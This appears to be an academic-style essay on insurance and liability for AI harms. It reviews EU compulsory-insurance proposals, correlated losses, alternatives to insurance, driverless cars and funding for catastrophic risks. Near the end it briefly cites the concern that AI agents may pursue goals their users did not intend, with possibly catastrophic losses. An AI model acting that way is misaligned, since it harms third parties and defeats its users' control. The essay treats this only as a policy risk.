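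Armilla, backed by Lloyd's syndicates in London, covers legal liability and other losses from AI errors up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Both limits are far above the €2 million that the European Parliament wanted operators to insure for death or personal injury, but a high limit only helps if the policy covers the injury. The largest AI companies need much more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion settlement out of its own funds.

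### Scarce cover and uninsurable risks

Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Some offer cover for declining model performance, others for false output, copyright claims or deepfakes. Many older policies neither expressly include nor exclude AI risks, so whether a loss is covered depends on disputes over wording. They relied on insurers' public statements, so their results are an upper bound on explicit cover and do not predict which claims insurers will pay.

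Some of the threats that Leung and colleagues place beyond ordinary insurance are familiar. Insurers have long refused to cover intentional wrongdoing, and a badly designed AI agent that attackers can easily hijack needs better controls before it can be insured. Leung and colleagues identify only one new obstacle, which is that so many businesses depend on the same few AI models that one defect could harm them all at once.

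Losses that hit many firms at once undermine risk pooling. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a €1 million loss. If the accidents are independent, it will pay about 100 claims in a typical year and almost never more than 130. If all the firms use the same model and a single defect would hit every one of them, the fair premium is still €10,000 each, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €10 billion in a bad one. AI lies somewhere between these two cases, and nobody knows where. CSIS therefore expects the largest shared losses to need government support, as nuclear accidents and terrorism have.

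Most of the other evidence suggests that cover is scarce but that insurers might learn to handle the risks. CSIS regards insurers' lack of information about their customers' AI as the most fundamental problem, and says that better incident data and independent inspections could reduce it. It also cites a June 2026 finding by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re that illustrates insurer ambiguity: restricted access to the most advanced models left insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that its insurers had competed on price and done little to make customers more secure. AI insurance could likewise become easy to buy without making customers more careful.

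There is much less evidence about Europe. CSIS describes the EU's stalled liability reforms but gives no figures for exclusions in European policies. Some European insurers, including Munich Re and the Lloyd's syndicates, are willing to cover AI, although Jia and colleagues found less demand in Germany and France than in the US and China. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025 and found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data, because insurers had little contact with their customers' use of AI. European court cases may not provide the missing data soon either. CSIS notes that the 1985 product liability rules led to few cases, and sees little reason to expect the new directive to change that before the end of the decade.

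## Who should carry a duty, for which AI systems, and in what form?

The European Parliament's draft would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance. Faure and Li think the high-risk category may help decide who should be strictly liable. But they think only the risk of insolvency justifies forcing people to guarantee payment, and a high-risk system isn't necessarily likely to bankrupt anyone.

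### High risk and insolvency risk

Faure and Li give the example of recruitment software, which the proposed AI Act classed as high-risk. They connect this risk with human dignity and agree that the law should reduce it, but they see no reason to assume that it could bankrupt the liable party. By contrast, drivers can cause injuries that cost far more than they own, which is why the law requires them to have insurance.

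Recruitment software is an imperfect example, because one biased program may reject thousands of applicants, and a small developer might not survive if many of them sued. The restaurant robot shows the reverse mismatch, since the draft might well have exempted it even though burns to several guests could ruin a small restaurant. In both examples, the need for compulsory insurance depends on the likely total of the claims and the wealth of whoever has to pay them.

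The draft's €2 million limit for deaths and injuries made the mismatch worse. A large company could have paid that from its own funds but would still have had to insure.

Faure and Li want evidence that a technology may cause serious damage, and that the damage may exceed the liable party's assets, before the state requires insurance for it. They found it striking that the European Parliament would require insurance for AI when hardly anyone knew how large the losses might be. EU environmental law had no general duty to insure, although environmental disasters had bankrupted operators and left victims without adequate compensation.

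Such evidence is easiest to find for frequent accidents. For a rare disaster, there may be no solid evidence until it happens. But Faure and Li ask only for evidence that risks of extensive damage "may emerge", so a convincing technical account of how a disaster could happen might be enough. They do not say how convincing it would have to be.

### Why insurance alone is too narrow

If the law accepts only insurance, an insurer that refuses cover also stops the firm from operating. Faure and Li warn that insurers would in effect license AI, and that useful technology might stay off the market. Faure raised the same problem in 2006. He saw nothing wrong with insurers making their customers safer, but he did not want them deciding who may do business, especially where one insurer dominates. He also opposed forcing insurers to accept every customer, because the power to refuse is one of their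 main tools against moral hazard.

Other laws give firms more choice. International conventions on nuclear liability accept insurance or other financial security. The EU's 2009 directive on storing carbon dioxide underground does too, and the Commission's guidance on it lists funds, escrow accounts, bank guarantees and letters of credit. Faure and Li say the Parliament considered only insurance. This is slightly unfair, since the draft would also have counted "voluntary corporate insurance funds", but it is unclear what would have qualified as such a fund.

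Another advantage of a duty that covers a whole technology is that it applies to rich and poor operators alike, though a rich one could comply by showing that it has the money to pay damages.

Relying on one's own reserves is called self-insurance. BP had no insurance when the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, yet it paid for enormous damage itself. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt before paying for all the damage, so someone must check that a self-insured firm has enough money and still has it years later. Major oil companies also use captive insurers, which they own. A captive can keep money for claims separate from the rest of the business, but it protects victims only if its owner puts enough money into it.

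With a bank guarantee, the bank pays if the firm does not, then tries to recover the money from the firm. Some bonds work similarly. The firm still bears the loss in the end, so it has more reason to be careful than a fully insured firm. But a bank usually wants collateral, so a guarantee is more useful to a firm with valuable property and little cash than to a start-up with neither.

Firms can also share risks among themselves. Shipowners do this through Protection and Indemnity Clubs, mutual associations that cover oil pollution and other third-party claims. Many hospitals share malpractice risks in a similar way. Members know their business better than an outside insurer does, and they pay for one another's mistakes, so they have the knowledge and the motive to monitor each other. Faure and Li think such a scheme could work where a hospital is liable for a fatal mistake by a diagnostic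 AI. It would work less well if all the member hospitals used the same defective model, because they would all need money at the same time.

Someone has to judge whether each arrangement is good enough. In 2006 Faure proposed that the authority that licenses the activity should do this and set the amount case by case. That is practical for a chemical plant, which needs a permit anyway. Most AI systems do not need a permit, so the state would have to find or create an authority that understands both AI risks and company finances.

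### Must cover exist before the duty?

Faure and Li say the state should impose a duty only if enough financial cover is clearly available. Otherwise, the duty would amount to a ban. But insurers may have little reason to develop a product until enough customers want it, and a legal duty would create that demand.

Faure's evidence from 2006 is mixed. Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990 required owners of installations that could cause significant damage to have insurance or sufficient financial guarantees, and the market seems to have had trouble supplying them. The US Oil Pollution Act of the same year also required financial security, apparently without detailed talks with insurers beforehand, but the US market developed new insurance and other financial products, and firms could comply without problems.

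Faure thought competition probably explained the difference, since the American insurance market was more competitive than the German one. Two cases cannot prove this explanation, but they weaken the claim that cover must come first. The German case also shows the limits of Faure and Li's preferred solution, because the German law already accepted guarantees other than insurance.

Legislators could ask insurers in advance whether they would offer cover, but Faure warned that the answers are not always reliable. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect the supply to grow anyway, predicting that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They compare today's small AI policies with the beginnings of cyber insurance, now a $16.6 billion business in the US. If they are right, a state that announced a duty to insure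 several years ahead would run less risk of banning the technology by accident. But a larger market would not guarantee cover for the most dangerous systems.

### One duty-holder and a direct claim

The Parliament's draft would have required both frontend and backend operators to insure. The restaurant robot's owner and the company running its software remotely might each have paid for cover against the same accident. Faure and Li would avoid this duplication by putting the duty only on the party that controls the activity.

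They take the rest of the design largely from motor insurance. In Europe, cover attaches to the vehicle, and an injured person can claim directly from the insurer. If the robot's owner had such a policy, the burned guest would not have to work out whether the owner or the software developer was to blame. The insurer would pay her and could then try to recover the money from the developer.

The insurer also could not refuse to pay her on the ground that the owner had broken the terms of the policy. This protects victims but weakens the insurer's control over its customer. Suppose the policy requires regular maintenance and the owner skips it. The insurer must still pay the guest and then try to recover the money from the owner, who may not have it. Faure described this problem in 2006 as one reason insurers dislike compulsory cover.

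Some victims will not be able to show which system harmed them. Faure and Li say that if compensation is the real aim, a guarantee fund may have to pay in such cases. The Parliament rejected publicly funded compensation as a general way to fill gaps in insurance, but a levy on premiums could finance a fund.

Faure and Li would allow the law to limit the cover it requires without capping liability. If the law requires €2 million of cover and an accident causes €5 million of harm, the insurer pays €2 million and the operator still owes €3 million. If liability were capped at €2 million, the victims would bear the remaining €3 million even if the operator could easily pay it.

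### Driverless cars as a test

Faure and Li write that the direct claim in motor insurance already protects people injured by autonomous vehicles. They accept that insurers might refuse to cover fully autonomous cars, or charge too much, but they see no problem with liability for victims.

The Estonian lawyers Luik and Kinkar (2025) are less confident. In *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, they point out that the EU's Motor Insurance Directive harmonises insurance but not the liability it covers. A liability insurer generally pays only if the insured is liable.

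Suppose a fully autonomous car hits a pedestrian because of a software fault. In a country that applies strict liability, the owner is liable and the insurer pays, but in a country that requires fault, the owner may have done nothing wrong and so not be liable. If a hacker caused the crash, the owner could plead force majeure in most legal systems, even under strict liability. The pedestrian could sue the manufacturer over a software fault, but the manufacturer may escape liability through the development-risk defence. The people inside the car may also have no claim, since none of them was driving and perhaps no one was at fault.

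Luik and Kinkar would amend the directive so that motor insurance covers these new risks on the same terms as the old ones. Owners could no longer avoid liability by arguing that they were not at fault or that the vehicle was hacked. The insurer would pay the victim and then pursue the hacker or anyone else ultimately liable. They would also allow the operator, such as someone controlling a car through an app, to be held liable. The directive gives the Commission until December 2030 to report on autonomous vehicles, which Luik and Kinkar think is too late.

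Faure and Li reject separate compulsory policies for cyberattacks or manufacturers, because each would cover only some accidents and leave owners and victims with several overlapping systems. They also reject a no-fault scheme, which pays regardless of who is liable, partly because they expect it to increase moral hazard. That objection is weaker for a car whose passengers cannot control its driving. Their own proposal would also come close to a no-fault scheme for pedestrians.

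Their analysis matters beyond cars. Without the strict liability that the Parliament proposed, a compulsory policy could leave many AI accidents uncovered.

### Objections to compulsion

Insurance Europe thinks that compulsory insurance needs similar risks, enough data, competition, reinsurance (insurance for insurers) and insurers who want to offer cover, and that AI does not meet these conditions. In its view, a duty to insure could raise premiums, discourage new insurance products and make policyholders less careful. Insurance Europe also raises a practical problem that Faure and Li overlook. The state can find car owners in a vehicle register, but there is no obvious list of everyone who operates AI.

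This argument is strong against the Parliament's general duty but weaker against a duty limited to, say, delivery robots in public streets, which resemble one another and which a city could register. If a firm could offer a guarantee instead of insurance, insurers would remain free to refuse customers.

Geistfeld (2026) raises another objection, this time to strict liability itself. *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* argues that it would make people pay twice for insurance against the same injuries. The burned guest may already have health insurance. If the restaurant must also insure against her medical costs, it will raise its prices, and many diners will pay for cover they already have. Strict liability may make AI safer, but Geistfeld says it still leaves people worse off if the extra safety is worth less to them than the added cost of insurance.

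Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, gives a reason to prefer the company's insurance. Health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so their premiums give nobody a reason to choose safer ones, whereas a company that pays for the injuries has one. Geistfeld's argument is also weaker when a delivery robot hits a passer-by, who may never have bought anything from the company. But if he is right about ordinary consumer products, the state has less reason to impose strict liability on them, and so less need for compulsory insurance to support it.

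### AI agents and very large losses

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) also reject a single rule for all AI. They write about American law, and the research arm of a Japanese insurer funded their work. They see a weak case for requiring makers of driverless cars to buy insurance, because a large manufacturer can pay a steady stream of claims out of its revenue, while a single claim could ruin an individual driver. They also expect these cars to become safer as the technology improves.

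Weil and colleagues find a compelling case for compulsory insurance covering AI agents and AI-related cyberattacks. Better technology should reduce accidents caused by systems that are not capable enough, but it may increase the harm when a system pursues goals its user did not intend or when someone uses it to attack others. The losses could be catastrophic, and many developers are start-ups that could not pay large damages. The argument meets Faure and Li's test when applied to start-ups and to any larger company whose possible losses exceed its assets.

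Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent. He would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and require them to carry insurance. He puts the duty on developers because he expects users to have less control over the danger as AI systems become more autonomous. Faure and Li's rule about control could also put the duty on developers, even though their motor insurance model suggests placing it on whoever puts the system into use.

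In the US, one pool, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on liability cover for nuclear plants. Its specialised engineers inspect the plants, and it shares its safety recommendations. The industry also has its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which once shared ignored warnings with a utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the chief executive's dismissal. Trout expects insurers of catastrophic AI risks to supervise developers in a similar way. But a monopoly pool would also have the power that worries Faure and Li, since a developer it refused could not get cover elsewhere.

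Unlike Faure and Li, Trout would cap liability and make the developer the only party liable. He argues that a firm cannot pay more than its assets, so a cap well above them, combined with compulsory insurance, improves on unlimited liability that nobody can enforce. This argument supports compulsory insurance better than it supports the cap. If a developer with $10 billion must carry $50 billion of cover, the policy limits the insurer's loss to $50 billion with or without a liability cap. Without the cap, victims could also claim against the developer's own $10 billion. A cap may still encourage investment, which is part of Trout's aim.

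### When nobody could pay

Some possible AI disasters would cost more than any company or insurer owns. Faure and Li do not analyse this case, and their conditions for compulsory insurance conflict here. The danger of serious damage and insolvency is greatest, which is a strong reason to require insurance. But the market cannot guarantee the full sum, so requiring cover for all of it would in effect ban the systems that could cause such disasters.

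Faure and Li's distinction between required cover and liability offers a partial solution. The state could require as much security as firms can obtain and leave them liable for the rest, which would improve their incentives to take care. In the invented example used earlier for the judgment-proof problem, spending on care rises with the square root of the amount at stake. If the insurer can observe the firm's care, and its cover plus the firm's assets equal a tenth of the possible harm, the firm spends about 32% of the ideal amount on care, and an accident is about three times as likely as it should be.

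Investors could supply more money through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explores. They put up money in advance, earn interest on it, and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Faure and Li also list capital markets among the alternatives to insurance. But investors would face the same shortage of data as insurers.

Weil and colleagues suggest making developers pay after near misses. Suppose an AI agent causes $50,000 of damage and also creates a 0.001% chance of a disaster costing $5 trillion. The court would add the expected cost of that disaster, $50 million, to the $50,000 as punitive damages. But the probability is hard to know, and if a jury thought it was 0.01%, the punitive damages would be $500 million.

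In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that courts could estimate such risks consistently, and thinks developers might spend money on lawyers instead of safety. He proposes that the government insure these risks and charge developers a fee each time they train a model above a certain size. His nuclear precedent suggests a weakness in this kind of fee. The US government based its fees for nuclear plants on their maximum power output, so once an operator had chosen a plant's size, extra care did not reduce its fee.

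To set better fees, the government would survey independent experts and developers about the risks. It would pay more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, which is designed to make honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Developers would still gain from understating the risks, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Some of the revenue would subsidize safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that several developers support. Under the standard formula for these subsidies, a project with four contributions of $1 million would receive $16 million in total, while one with a single contribution of $4 million would get no subsidy.

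Trout acknowledges that even governments could not pay after an existential catastrophe, one that threatened humanity's survival. For that risk, his fee would work as a tax on dangerous development, useful only if it made developers more careful beforehand. A duty of financial security cannot do more than that, because there would be no one left to pay or to compensate.
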